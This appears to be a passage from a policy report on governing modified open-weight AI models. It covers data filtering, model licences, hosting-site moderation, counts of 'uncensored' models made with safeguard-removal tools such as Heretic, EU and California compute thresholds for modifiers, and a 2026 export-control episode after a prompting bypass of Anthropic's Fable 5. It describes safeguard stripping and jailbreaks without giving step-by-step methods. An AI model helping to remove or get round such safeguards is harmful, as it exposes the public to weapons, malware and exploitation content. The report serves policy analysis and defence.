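Filtering can do little to prevent hacking. A model that can find and repair a flaw in a program has most of the skill needed to exploit it, and removing that skill would mean removing much of its programming ability. Roland and colleagues acknowledge that clean separation may be impossible when wanted and unwanted abilities overlap this much. Their cybersecurity module held what the model learned from research papers, while the shared block learned from ordinary code. They measured how well the model predicted text, not whether it could break into a computer. Planning and persuasion pose the same problem, because models can learn them from almost any kind of text.

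Leaving material out of training also works poorly on tendencies, such as producing insults or going along with harmful requests. Earlier studies found that models trained without toxic text were sometimes easier to manipulate, even after safety training. *Deep Ignorance* suggests that such behaviour can emerge without the removed examples because it needs no precise knowledge, whereas a technical fact comes from a small number of documents.

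*Position* (2026) warns that filters for dangerous knowledge also let a developer suppress any other information it considers unwanted.

### Where filtering is plausible

The best candidates for leaving out are narrow technical subjects that models learn from relatively few documents, which an attacker would struggle to collect again. Examples include specialised parts of biology, chemistry and nuclear physics. Public sequence databases already hold most of the data needed to restore the knowledge left out of a protein model. Maiwald and colleagues and Righetti and colleagues therefore recommend controlling access to data, with Righetti and colleagues emphasising new datasets on viruses likely to cause pandemics. Maiwald and colleagues also found that a model trained without certain families of viruses didn't readily learn about them from data on other families, which gives this approach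 some support.

Public tests of filtering have used models trained with far less compute than the leading ones. The models in *Deep Ignorance* took about 2.3 × 10²² FLOP to train, roughly a thousandth of the usual estimate for GPT-4. Larger models lose more from filtering, according to Rathi and Radford, Roland and colleagues, and Maiwald and colleagues, but it is unsettled whether they also become harder to retrain. Several leading developers said by 2025 that they filter their pretraining data, but *Deep Ignorance* found that none had published precise details of what they removed or how they checked the result. Developers have to filter before pretraining begins, so the method can't help with open-weight models that have already learned the material.

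## What can licences and hosting sites do once weights are public?

Licences and hosting sites can make altered models harder to find and less convenient to use, but they can't recall a copy that somebody has already downloaded. A licence gives the developer legal grounds to object to what people do with a model. A hosting site, such as Hugging Face for models or GitHub for code, can delete files and close accounts. These powers mainly affect people who lack the skill or patience to alter a model themselves and would rather download an altered one.

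### What the licences allow

All the common licences let people modify the weights. They differ in what people may do with the result and what must accompany each copy.

Meta's Llama licence lets people use, copy, distribute and modify the models for free. In return, according to a summary by Tech Jacks Solutions, users must display "Built with Llama", start the name of any model they build from Llama with "Llama", and follow an Acceptable Use Policy. The policy prohibits uses including illegal activity, child sexual abuse material, and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons.

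Google's *Gemma Terms of Use* covers Gemma models before version 4. Anyone who passes on a modified Gemma must state prominently that they changed the files, include a copy of the terms, and bind the next user to the same limits on use. These duties also apply to a different model trained on Gemma's outputs to perform similarly to Gemma. The terms contain no separate ban on removing safeguards, so any such limit has to come from the Prohibited Use Policy, which the terms incorporate.

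| Licence | May users modify the weights? | Limits on use | What a modifier must pass on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Community License | Yes | Acceptable Use Policy | The licence, attribution and a name starting with "Llama" |
| Gemma Terms of Use (before Gemma 4) | Yes | Prohibited Use Policy | The terms, the limits on use and a notice of changes |
| Responsible-AI licences (RAIL) | Usually | A list of harmful uses in the licence itself | Usually the same limits on use |
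| Apache 2.0 | Yes | None | The licence, existing notices and a notice of changes |
| MIT | Yes | None | The licence and copyright notice |

*Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) found that licences with usage policies were gaining share of Hugging Face downloads from unrestricted ones. But in 2026 two of the largest developers, Google and Meta, released Gemma 4 and Muse Glimmer under Apache 2.0, which has no usage policy. In *Gemma 4* (2026), Google praised the licence's "well-understood terms for modification, reuse, and further development". Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about language models, called Meta's choice a step up from "the janky Llama licenses of old". Under Apache 2.0, someone can remove Gemma 4's safeguards and publish the modified model without breaching the licence, provided they include the required notices.

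Software-freedom groups have long opposed licences that restrict how people use software. In a statement reposted in Tux Machines' *Licensing / Legal* (2026), the Free Software Foundation calls responsible-AI licences unethical because users should be free to run a program for any purpose. It adds that these licences haven't become very popular. The Open Source Initiative's *Meta's LLaMa license is still not Open Source* makes a similar objection to Meta's terms. Besides these objections of principle, there is a practical one, which is that a licence won't stop a criminal planning a chemical attack.

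### What a developer can do about a breach

If someone breaks the Gemma terms, Google may end the agreement, and that person must then delete every copy of Gemma and of any model derived from it. Google also reserves the right to restrict use "remotely or otherwise", but it can't do this to a downloaded copy. It could sue in California if it could identify the person behind the account.

A developer's legal options also depend on whether copyright protects weights, which remains unsettled. US copyright law requires a human author, and a training program sets the weights automatically. Developers can argue that people chose the data, the design and the settings. If copyright applies, the developer can demand that any website remove an unlicensed copy, whoever uploaded it. If it doesn't, the licence is only a contract, and a contract generally binds only people who agreed to it. Google tries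 to bind every user of Gemma by treating any use as acceptance of its terms, "regardless of the source that you obtained it from". A court might not enforce that against someone who downloaded an altered copy and never saw the terms.

Developers have still had material removed without settling the question, because US law protects a hosting site from liability if it acts promptly on a copyright notice. In March 2023, after the weights of Meta's first Llama model had leaked, Meta sent a notice to GitHub. GitHub's record (2023) shows that it applied the notice to a network of 403 repositories, because Meta alleged that all or most of the copies infringed to the same extent as the original. GitHub was following its procedure for large networks, so its action is little evidence of whether Meta's claim would have won in court.

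Techyon's *Heretic has been served a legal notice by Meta, Inc* summarises a Reddit post by the project behind Heretic, a free tool for removing safeguards. The project said it had received a legal notice on Meta's behalf in 2026 and had removed all Llama derivatives from the repositories it controls. It also set up a mirror of its code in Germany, planned more, and began work on ways to keep its models available without relying on any one service. This account is second-hand and gives only the project's side. If it is accurate, Meta got one publisher's Llama models taken down, but the tool stayed available and became harder to remove. Because the project complied, no court had to consider Meta's claim.

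A developer can also act only on its own models. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), a survey by the AI security company 10a Labs, found that 57% of the altered models on Hugging Face came from Western originals and 38% from Chinese ones, mostly Alibaba's Qwen. Meta's Llama accounted for 52% of the Western-derived models whose base the company could identify, or roughly 30% of all altered models. Even perfect enforcement by Meta would therefore leave about 70% in place.

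### How far safeguard removal has spread

In May 2026 the Financial Times and Alice, an AI security company, tested altered versions of Meta's and Google's models. *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*, The Irish Times' republication of the story, reports that the altered models responded to prompts about biological weapons, malware and child exploitation. The Financial Times removed the safeguards from Llama 3.3 in under ten minutes without specialist hardware. Google called the technique "a known technical challenge facing all open models". Meta declined to comment. The tests show how easy removal has become, but they don't measure how accurate or useful the dangerous answers were.

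Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who wrote Heretic, told the newspaper that people had used it to make more than 3,500 models, which had received 13 million downloads. He also said he had removed Gemma 4's safeguards within 90 minutes of its release. Other counts cover different periods and kinds of model:

| Source of the count | What it covers | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Heretic's creator (his own figures) | Models made with his tool, late 2025 to May 2026 | Over 3,500, with 13 million downloads |
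| NPR | Models on Hugging Face altered by one popular technique, 2026 | Over 6,000, up from about 600 in 2024 |
| *Consiglieres in the Shadow* | Altered models on Hugging Face, to about March 2025 | 11,598 |
| 10a Labs | Altered models on Hugging Face, January 2024 to early March 2026 | 3,471 originals and 8,164 repackaged copies |

NPR's count comes from WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*.

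The 10a Labs survey provides a rough check on the toolmaker's figure of 3,500 models by May. In the four and a half months after Heretic appeared, people published about 338 new altered originals a month, up from 89 before, and Heretic accounted for a little over half of them. That comes to around 800 by early March. The toolmaker's figure may be higher because it includes repackaged copies and growth over the next two months, and the survey may have missed some Heretic models because many models carry no sign of how they were made. Even so, it would be unwise to treat 3,500 as the number of distinct models.

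The academic counts have weaknesses too. 10a Labs used an AI classifier to sort the repositories, and nobody measured its error rate. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) found almost as many altered models a year earlier, so the two studies must have searched or classified differently. *Consiglieres* reports an average of 15,461 downloads per model, which implies about 179 million downloads in total, but one person or automated system can download the same model many times. None of these figures shows how many people use the models or how many of those users have harmful aims.

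Altered models do not always do what a user asks. In a 2025 study by Sokhansanj, which 10a Labs cites, they complied with about 74% of unsafe requests.

### What hosting sites forbid, and what stays up

Hugging Face's rules mostly concern what a model is for. *Hugging Face Content Policy*, a page on ConductAtlas, which tracks companies' terms, quotes a requirement that anyone uploading a model minimise the risk that it "could be used to generate child sexual exploitation material or pro-terror material". The policy also restricts content that attempts to generate malicious code, as ConductAtlas records elsewhere. The site may delete a model, suspend its owner or "unrank" it, which presumably makes it harder to find. Read strictly, these rules could cover many models that never refuse, but thousands of such models remain on the site.

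Enforcement relies partly on user reports. Hugging Face says it considers a model's origin, how its developers handle it and how people have used it. That leaves room for judgement, and the results have been uneven. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi Jinping* reports that the site removed models of China's president singing but left up similar ones of Joe Biden. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* found dozens of models for making pornographic images of female celebrities, which the site's own policy prohibits. These cases involve media generators rather than chatbots, but the same moderators handle both.

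Hugging Face has a security company automatically scan models for malicious code, according to *Hugging Face*, a page by Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety. The scan can protect people who download a file, but it doesn't test what the model will write.

GitHub hosts tools and applications built around altered models. It told the Financial Times that it bans content that directly supports unlawful active attacks or malware campaigns, but allows source code that could be used to develop malware, because such code is valuable to education and security research. That rule allows a general tool for removing safeguards but not a program being used in a current attack. 10a Labs found 1,643 applications on GitHub that use or recommend altered models, and classed 25% as explicitly malicious and the rest as ambiguous.

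### Labels, gates and tracing

Hugging Face can also mark a model's page "Not-For-All-Audience". *Consiglieres in the Shadow* found this label on only 16.52% of the altered models in its collection. The label warns people who find such a model by accident, but it won't deter anyone looking for one.

A gated download requires people to log in and accept conditions before they get the files, and some publishers also approve each request. This gives the developer a record of who agreed to the licence, which would help in a contract dispute. But one approved person can upload the files again without the gate.

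To find such copies, a site has to know which model each one came from. Comparing file hashes catches exact duplicates, but compressing a model to run on a home computer changes the file and its hash. Sites must then rely largely on what uploaders write. 10a Labs couldn't identify the original behind 6.3% of its entries, mostly repackaged models with new names and no record of their source. *Economies of Open Intelligence* relied on four people to check models by hand, including whether each was derived from another. Meta's naming rule and Google's notices of changes make honest modifiers easier to trace, but someone who ignores the use policy can ignore these terms too.

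### Companies that run altered models

Some companies run altered models on their own servers and sell access to them. Abliteration.ai launched such a service in September 2026, offering altered versions of several models, including GLM-5.3, a leading Chinese open-weight model. SC Media's *Abliteration.ai launches service for uncensored AI models* reports that the service is meant to help security teams reproduce attacks and test agents. Customers can add their own content filters, and the company is working on preventing violence, but the service had no robust identity checks at launch.

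Another company, Venice.ai, commissioned an altered version of a model made by the French developer Mistral, and sells access to one of its uncensored models for $0.20 per million input tokens. Other people then uploaded 73 repackaged versions of the commissioned model to Hugging Face, which made the commercial product available as a free download too.

Companies that sell access to hosted models that refuse less have the same controls as any other provider, but they have little commercial reason to be strict because fewer refusals are what their customers are paying for. They could still verify who their customers are, which would inconvenience a professional security team much less than a blanket ban.

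### Is it worth removing altered models?

The best argument for intervention by hosting sites is that convenience strongly affects use. New GitHub applications built on altered models rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 by late 2025. The rise began before Heretic existed, at about the time that Ollama, a program that downloads and runs a model with one command, became an easy source of altered models. Applications mention Ollama three times as often as direct downloads from Hugging Face. The timing doesn't prove that Ollama caused the rise, but it is consistent with developers using whatever is easiest to install. If Ollama and Hugging Face stopped hosting these models, some people would probably not look elsewhere.

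Supply is also concentrated, with three accounts producing 52% of the repackaged copies. Closing a few accounts would therefore affect far more downloads than pursuing over a thousand separate producers, but it is less clear how long the effect would last. One of the three has already disappeared from Hugging Face, but 10a Labs says copies of its 936 models persist elsewhere. Much of the repackaging is automated, so others could take it over.

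Licences and hosting sites are most likely to stop people with little skill, a few of whom may be dangerous. NPR reports that someone in a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research explosives for an attack on a building. NPR calls this kind of evidence anecdotal, and better evidence is hard to get for models that run offline.

Copies of a model can survive its removal from a hosting site, as opponents of removal point out. When Civitai, a site for sharing image models, announced a ban on models of real people, its users organised to save the models and uploaded them to Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. The announcement gave users time to do this, so a site that intends to remove models should probably do so before announcing it.

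Removal also affects legitimate users. Security researchers use altered models to imitate attackers, and police may use them to simulate terrorist plots. Weidmann objects more broadly, arguing that a handful of companies shouldn't decide what everyone else may ask, and that restricting these models would leave them in the hands of the powerful. Vetted access would meet the researchers' needs, but somebody would still have to decide who qualifies, so it wouldn't resolve Weidmann's objection.

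The ten-minute test weakens the case for deleting small altered models from Hugging Face, because they are the easiest to replace. Anyone who can follow brief instructions can make another, unless the tools become hard to find too. About 41% of the altered models have between 3 and 8 billion weights, which suits laptops and home computers. The largest open-weight models need far more memory, so most people can use them only through a company that runs them. Identity checks at those companies would cover the most capable altered models and leave a record of who used them.

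## What does the law require of people who modify a model?

Most people who fine-tune a model or build a scaffold around it have no duties under the laws written for AI developers. The European Union has the most detailed rule on modifiers, but it is aimed at those who use more than a third as much computation as the original training took. Removing safeguards takes far less computation than that and can cost a few dollars. Ordinary law still applies, so a prosecutor can charge someone who commits a crime with an altered model, and a victim can sue.

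### The EU's one-third test

The EU's AI Act puts duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose AI model, which usually means whoever develops the model and places it on the EU market under their own name. Under the Act, one model can be fine-tuned into another, but the Act doesn't specify when someone who does this becomes a provider. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain when this happens. The guidelines aren't binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with authority, but the Commission bases its enforcement of these duties on them.

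The Commission generally treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. Above 10²⁵ FLOP, the Act presumes that the model poses "systemic risk", a category that covers the most advanced models and carries heavier duties.

In the Commission's view, a downstream modifier becomes a provider only by significantly changing a model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicator of such a change is

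C(modification) > C(original) / 3

where each C is an amount of training computation. A modifier may not know the original figure or be able to estimate it. The threshold is then a third of 10²⁵ FLOP (about 3.3 × 10²⁴) for a model with systemic risk, and a third of 10²³ FLOP (about 3.3 × 10²²) for any other general-purpose model.

The threshold is relative because the same fine-tuning takes more computation on a larger model. If a model has N weights, its developer trained it on D tokens and the modifier trains it on another D′, then at six operations per weight per token the ratio is

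6 · N · D′ / (6 · N · D) = D′ / D

So for ordinary fine-tuning, the test roughly asks whether the modifier used more than a third as many tokens as the original developer.

The Commission's earlier draft used a fixed threshold of about 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, according to Mason Hayes & Curran's *EU Commission consultation on draft general purpose AI guidelines*. A company could train a model with 8 billion weights on about 62 billion tokens before reaching that threshold, but a model with a trillion weights on only 500 million, an amount many ordinary companies could reach.

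### A worked example

Take a model whose original training used 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and a company that fine-tunes it with 0.1% as much computation.

1. The threshold is a third of the original figure, or 10²⁵ FLOP.
2. The fine-tuning uses 3 × 10²² FLOP, over 300 times less.
3. On 1,000 high-end processors that each sustain 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP a second, the fine-tuning takes about 21 hours. Reaching the threshold would take about 289 days.
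4. At $3 an hour per processor, the fine-tuning costs about $62,500, and reaching the threshold would cost about $21 million.

This company would have exceeded the draft's threshold tenfold, but it is well below the threshold in the final guidelines, even if it has to use the fallback of 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

The fallback can have odd results for smaller models. Suppose a developer trained a model with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, slightly too little for the presumption of systemic risk. If it publishes that figure, a modifier can use up to 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP without taking on new duties. If it doesn't, and nobody can estimate the figure, the threshold falls to 3.3 × 10²² FLOP, about 90 times lower, so a modifier may take on duties simply because the developer kept the figure secret.

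When the Commission published the guidelines in July 2025, it thought that few modifications would meet the test, which it called "primarily forward-looking". It named no modifier who had met it. None of the techniques whose compute Davidson and colleagues estimated would have met it, including Minerva, which used the most, at about 10% of pretraining compute. The training that produced OpenAI's first reasoning models probably wouldn't have met it either, since Epoch AI estimated that it added less than 20% to the compute already used. An outsider could therefore achieve one of the largest gains on record without becoming a provider.

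### What a modifier above the threshold must do

A modifier who becomes a provider has to document the changes for regulators and for companies that build on the model. They also need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training content. These duties cover only the modification and the data used for it, not the original model. A modifier based outside the EU must also appoint a representative there. Publishing the model under a free and open-source licence can remove the documentation and representative duties, unless the model has systemic risk.

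If the original model has systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified one does too. The modifier must then notify the Commission within two weeks, test the model (including by trying to make it misbehave), assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also require a provider to recall a model from the market.

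### Who answers for smaller changes

Below the threshold, the original developer normally remains the model's only provider. The developer's own later training counts as part of the same model, so a model that starts below 10²⁵ FLOP can later exceed that amount. If the model has systemic risk, the developer must keep assessing and reducing that risk for as long as the model is in use.

The guidelines are less clear about risks that other people add. The European Commission justifies the one-third threshold partly by arguing that the original provider can't reasonably foresee how such large modifications will change the risk. This suggests that a provider should consider the smaller changes it can foresee. Among the most foreseeable is that someone will cheaply remove the model's safeguards, but the Commission doesn't mention it there.

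The Commission notes that when a model is fine-tuned through an API, control of the weights may help determine who modified it. A customer who fine-tunes GPT-4.1 through OpenAI's service never holds the weights, so the Commission could treat OpenAI as the modifier.

A downstream company can also have legal duties without doing any training. If a developer clearly excludes its model from the EU market and another company builds it into a product sold there, the second company becomes the model's provider. The Act has separate rules for AI systems, the finished products that contain models. Someone who builds a scaffold around a model and sells the result may have duties as the provider of that system, even if they leave the weights unchanged.

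### California's two approaches

California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have regulated "covered models" that took more than 10²⁶ FLOP and over $100 million to train. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) describes how the bill treated modifications. Fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, at a cost of more than $10 million, would have created a new covered model. Fine-tuning below either threshold would have produced a "covered model derivative". That category also included unmodified copies, copies changed by methods other than fine-tuning, and copies combined with other software, which would include many scaffolds.

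The bill would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent critical harm from derivatives as well as from the original model. A developer who published weights would therefore have had to consider what others might do with them. This responsibility was much broader than what the EU guidelines clearly impose, and it worried developers of open-weight models.

SB 1047 also had a gap. If a developer trained a model with 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP and later fine-tuned it with another 5 × 10²⁵, the total of 1.4 × 10²⁶ would be above the threshold. But on Pistillo and Villalobos's reading, the fine-tuning wouldn't have counted, because the starting model wasn't covered.

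SB 53, which California enacted in 2025, closes this gap. Its threshold is also 10²⁶ FLOP, but the total includes any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". The law would therefore cover the model in the example. It has no category of derivatives, and a customer's training doesn't count towards the original developer's total. The wording is less clear for a company that lightly fine-tunes someone else's frontier model. On a literal reading, that company's total could include the original training, so the law would cover companies that had done very little training themselves.

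| Law | Status | When a modification brings new duties | Original developer's responsibility for other people's changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, as the Commission reads it | In force | Above a third of the original training computation | Unclear, but probably includes foreseeable smaller changes to models with systemic risk |
| California SB 1047 | Vetoed in 2024 | At least 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP and over $10 million, on a model already covered | Reasonable care over derivatives |
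| California SB 53 | Enacted in 2025 | When the total, including the developer's later training, exceeds 10²⁶ FLOP | No separate duty for derivatives |

### What a computation test misses

Computation predicts a newly trained model's capability reasonably well, but it is a poor measure of how much a modification has changed a model. *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* (Afdideh, Seoane and Abtahi, 2026) describes 48 techniques for changing a trained model. It cites Hacker and Holweg's argument that the one-third test may miss techniques that substantially alter a model's behaviour with negligible computation. Two such techniques are knowledge editing, which changes particular facts stored in a model, and activation steering, which alters the model's internal signals while it runs. The taxonomy doesn't measure how much danger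 each technique adds, and many of the 48 have routine uses.

Safeguard removal is a clearer example. The $1.60 attack described earlier, on a model with 8 billion weights, used about 7.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. If the original developer had trained that model on 15 trillion tokens, the one-third threshold would be 2.4 × 10²³ FLOP, roughly 300,000 times the compute used in the attack.

Pistillo and Villalobos worry more about developers who avoid regulation by keeping each model's training below a compute threshold. They wrote about the AI Act and a 2023 US executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. The order didn't specify whether fine-tuning counted towards its 10²⁶ FLOP threshold, so a developer could have trained a smaller model and called the rest of the training "fine-tuning".

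They propose counting fine-tuning once it exceeds 15% of the original training computation. This figure comes from a scaling law, a formula that relates a model's prediction error L to its training computation C:

L ∝ C^(−0.15)

Repeated measurements of L vary by about 1%, so Pistillo and Villalobos look for a 2% fall, which is unlikely to be chance. For L to drop to 0.98 of its old value, C has to grow by a factor of

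0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144

which is an increase of 14.4%, rounded up to 15%. In the worked example, 15% is 4.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is less than half the EU threshold, but still 150 times what the company used. The rule would expose retraining disguised as fine-tuning and leave cheap enhancements alone. It also relies on average prediction error, which may hardly move when a model gets much better at one dangerous task. Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge an exception even for broader gains, a method that drastically improved performance with 0.1% to 1% of the pretraining computation.

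Distillation is another loophole they identify. They estimate that it can cut training computation by a factor of up to about ten, and they want regulators to adjust for this. A student model trained with 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP could then count as 2 × 10²⁵, which is above the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The Commission later took a different approach, under which developers need not count the computation that trained the teacher model. For a model with systemic risk, however, they should count the computation used to generate any private training data, including discarded answers.

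Extra computation at run time is harder still to regulate. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times more computation at run time can substitute for about 100 times more in training. They recommend taking run-time computation into account, but a developer can't know in advance how much each customer will use. A threshold on training computation doesn't count run-time computation or a scaffold built around unchanged weights.

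### The case against a low threshold

A threshold low enough to cover a $1.60 attack would also cover a great many harmless projects. Regulators can keep track of the original developers. The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* reports that Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models that met the EU's 10²³ FLOP criterion and another 126 that might. By contrast, Hugging Face listed more than 80,000 modified versions of Llama alone at the end of 2024, according to Pistillo and Villalobos.

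The European Commission says in its *General FAQ* that it set the threshold high so that most people can adapt a model without excessive regulatory burden. This is a good reason not to demand risk assessments from a hospital that fine-tunes a model on its own letters. Such duties would also be hardest on small companies, and a regulator with tens of thousands of reports to read would probably overlook the few that mattered.

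But this is only an argument against a low computation threshold. A law that used a test other than computation could cover someone who deliberately removes safeguards without covering the hospital.

### Regulating modifiers or original developers

Williams and colleagues examine whether such duties should fall on the modifier or the original developer. Placing them on the modifier would let a regulator act against the person who created the risk, and would tell well-meaning modifiers what the law requires. Even a simple registration requirement would help regulators learn who is changing which models.

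Regulating modifiers is difficult mainly because there are many of them and they may not know enough to comply. A company that fine-tunes through an API can't inspect the weights and may not notice that its training has weakened a safeguard. If the law required safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough, there might not be enough experts to write or check them all.

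The alternative is to make original developers responsible for reducing the risk from modifications. A law could require them to test how modification might make a model dangerous, monitor fine-tuning, vet customers, or limit how much computation a customer may use. Many already do some of this voluntarily. There are few original developers, and most have the money and staff to comply.

This works much better for hosted models than for open-weight ones. If regulators punished developers for every harmful modification, developers might ban modifications altogether, which would protect their market position as well as the public. Williams and colleagues also warn that a developer could easily evade the rules by setting up a subsidiary to do training that the parent company isn't allowed to do. Treating the two companies as one would probably prevent this.

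Liability law could help even without new duties, because it can cover risks that legislators did not anticipate. However, a victim would have to show that a particular modification caused the harm, which is difficult when the evidence is inside a model that someone else runs.

Williams and colleagues recommend starting with voluntary guidance for both groups, then including modification risks in any regulation of original developers. They expect that some modifiers will eventually need duties too, and sketch three questions for choosing them:

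1. Does the law already regulate the original model? If not, the modifier has no duties.
2. Did the modifier knowingly make a significant change to its safeguards? If so, the modifier has duties.
3. If not, does the modifier have another reason to believe that the change created an unacceptable risk? Reasons could include a warning from the original developer, much better performance on tasks relevant to a dangerous field, or a large amount of computation.

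A regulated modifier would have to register, describe the changes and their purpose, and show either that the risk remains acceptable or that new safeguards control it. Williams and colleagues suggest exempting modifiers if the original developer has shown that the model can't pose an unacceptable risk even without safeguards.

The second question is the most useful part of this proposal because it covers safeguard removal regardless of cost and leaves most ordinary fine-tuning alone. Its reach depends on which models the law regulates. Training an 8-billion-weight model on 15 trillion tokens takes about 7 × 10²³ FLOP, so a law limited to models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP would exclude such a model. Models of around that size make up a large share of the altered models on Hugging Face, and the law would do little about most of the altered models now in circulation. That may be acceptable,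 since small models are less capable.

Enforcement would also be uneven, because someone who strips a model's safeguards at home and uploads it under a false name is unlikely to register, while a regulator could easily find a company that sells access to altered models.

### Tests based on capability

The best measure of a dangerous enhancement would be its effect on what the model can do. Williams and colleagues compare this with other criteria, and each has a serious weakness:

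| Test | What it would catch | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Computation used | Large-scale retraining | Misses cheap changes, and a modifier can stop just below the threshold |
| Changed safeguards | Safeguard removal, however cheap | Doesn't measure how dangerous the result is |
| Training data on a dangerous subject | Narrow gains, for example in virology | Hard to separate from ordinary biology |
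| Gain in capability | Potentially any enhancement, including scaffolds | Somebody has to test the modified model, after the change |
| Size of the modifier's company | Organisations that can afford to comply | Poor guide to risk |

Measurements of compute-equivalent gain aren't good enough to support a legal limit. A limit of 5 would have covered chain of thought under Davidson and colleagues' first estimate but mostly exempted it under their second. A test of specific dangerous abilities would be more relevant, though a small company may be unable to run one safely.

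EU law already has a capability-based test for original models. The European Commission can designate a general-purpose model as having systemic risk, regardless of how much computation was used to train it, if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. But the resulting duties fall on the model's provider, and someone who modifies a model using little computation usually isn't one. The Commission could argue that the threshold of one-third of the original model's training computation is only an indicator, and that a modification below it was still significant. Its *General FAQ*, though, presents this threshold as the condition for becoming a provider, so a modifier who had relied on the FAQ would have a strong objection.

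Aviation regulators judge modifications by their effects. In the US and EU, a company that makes a major change to a certified aircraft needs a supplemental certificate, which covers how the change affects the whole aircraft and not just the new part. Minor changes face lighter rules. Williams and colleagues suggest a similar division for AI models, with a full new evaluation only after major changes. This would suit companies that modify the most capable models and sell the results, because a regulator can identify them and they can pay for tests. It would be harder to enforce on people who modify downloaded models, because they never have to show the model to anyone, whereas aircraft owners have to bring their aircraft to an airport, where an inspector can ask for the certificate.

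## Can export controls and rules on computing power reach enhancements?

Export controls can cut foreign users off from a hosted model, and rules on computing power can expose very large training runs. Neither reaches the cheapest enhancements, which need only a published model and a little rented hardware.

US export controls require a licence before anyone sends certain goods, software or technology abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, runs the system. The rules also cover "deemed exports", in which a company releases controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States. This counts as an export to that person's home country, so a control on a model can apply to sharing it with the developer's own foreign employees.

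### Weights on the control list

Export controls suit model weights fairly well because weights are a file that someone can copy and send abroad, much like a chip design. In January 2025 the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, which mostly concerned chips, put some weights on the control list for the first time. The listing covered unpublished weights of models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, about five times the usual estimate for GPT-4. The licence requirement applied worldwide, with an exception for 18 allies and partners, according to King & Spalding's *Department of Commerce Issues Export Controls on Advanced Computing Chips*.

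The rule did not cover open-weight models. *The Open-Weight Paradox* criticises this as a gap that exempted most open AI development. A company would have needed a licence to send a leading closed model's weights to most foreign buyers, but anyone could have removed the safeguards from a published model and sent the result anywhere without one.

BIS announced in May 2025 that it wouldn't enforce the rule. In November 2026 it issued a new regulation that formally removed the rule, including the control on weights, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains.

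### The order of 12 June 2026

On 2 June 2026 the White House issued an executive order that set up a voluntary review of up to 30 days, in which developers could give the government access to powerful models before release. The order expressly ruled out compulsory licensing, according to *License to Model* (2026), an analysis by the law firm HSF Kramer. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used its export powers to require a licence for Anthropic's newest models.

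Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Amazon researchers found a way of prompting Fable that bypassed its safeguards and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, Fable also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. The technique changed only the prompt, so no control on weights or training would have affected it.

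The government learned of Amazon's report and sent Anthropic a letter at 5:21 pm on 12 June. HSF Kramer says the company had 90 minutes to comply. BIS calls this an "is informed" letter, a private notice that one company needs a licence for a particular export. Such letters take effect immediately, without public consultation, and BIS had previously used them to block sales of advanced chips to China.

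The letter covered every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including those who worked at Anthropic. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) warned that customers had a similar problem, because a foreign employee could be using Fable without logging in to it if the company's software sent requests to the model automatically.

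The two sides disagreed about how serious the flaw was. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said the flaw enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that weaker models, including its own Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could reproduce the one exploit. Anthropic was defending its own product, but it named the models it had compared, so others could check the claim.

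Anthropic argued in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that applying the same standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments". The objection is fair if a single narrow bypass is enough to withdraw a model, since Anthropic and many others doubt that anyone can prevent every bypass.

On 26 June a second letter allowed certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5. The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests, as Fortune (2026) reported. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged harmless coding requests more often. The company promised the government earlier access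 to future models and their safeguards, staff to help with testing, and computing power for joint research.

Within hours, the order stopped every customer from using either model in a scaffold or collecting its answers for distillation. It also stopped all ordinary work on the models. The order was possible only because Anthropic still held the weights. That same month, the Chinese company Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.2 under the MIT licence, and no government could switch off the copies people downloaded.

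### Is access to a hosted model an export?

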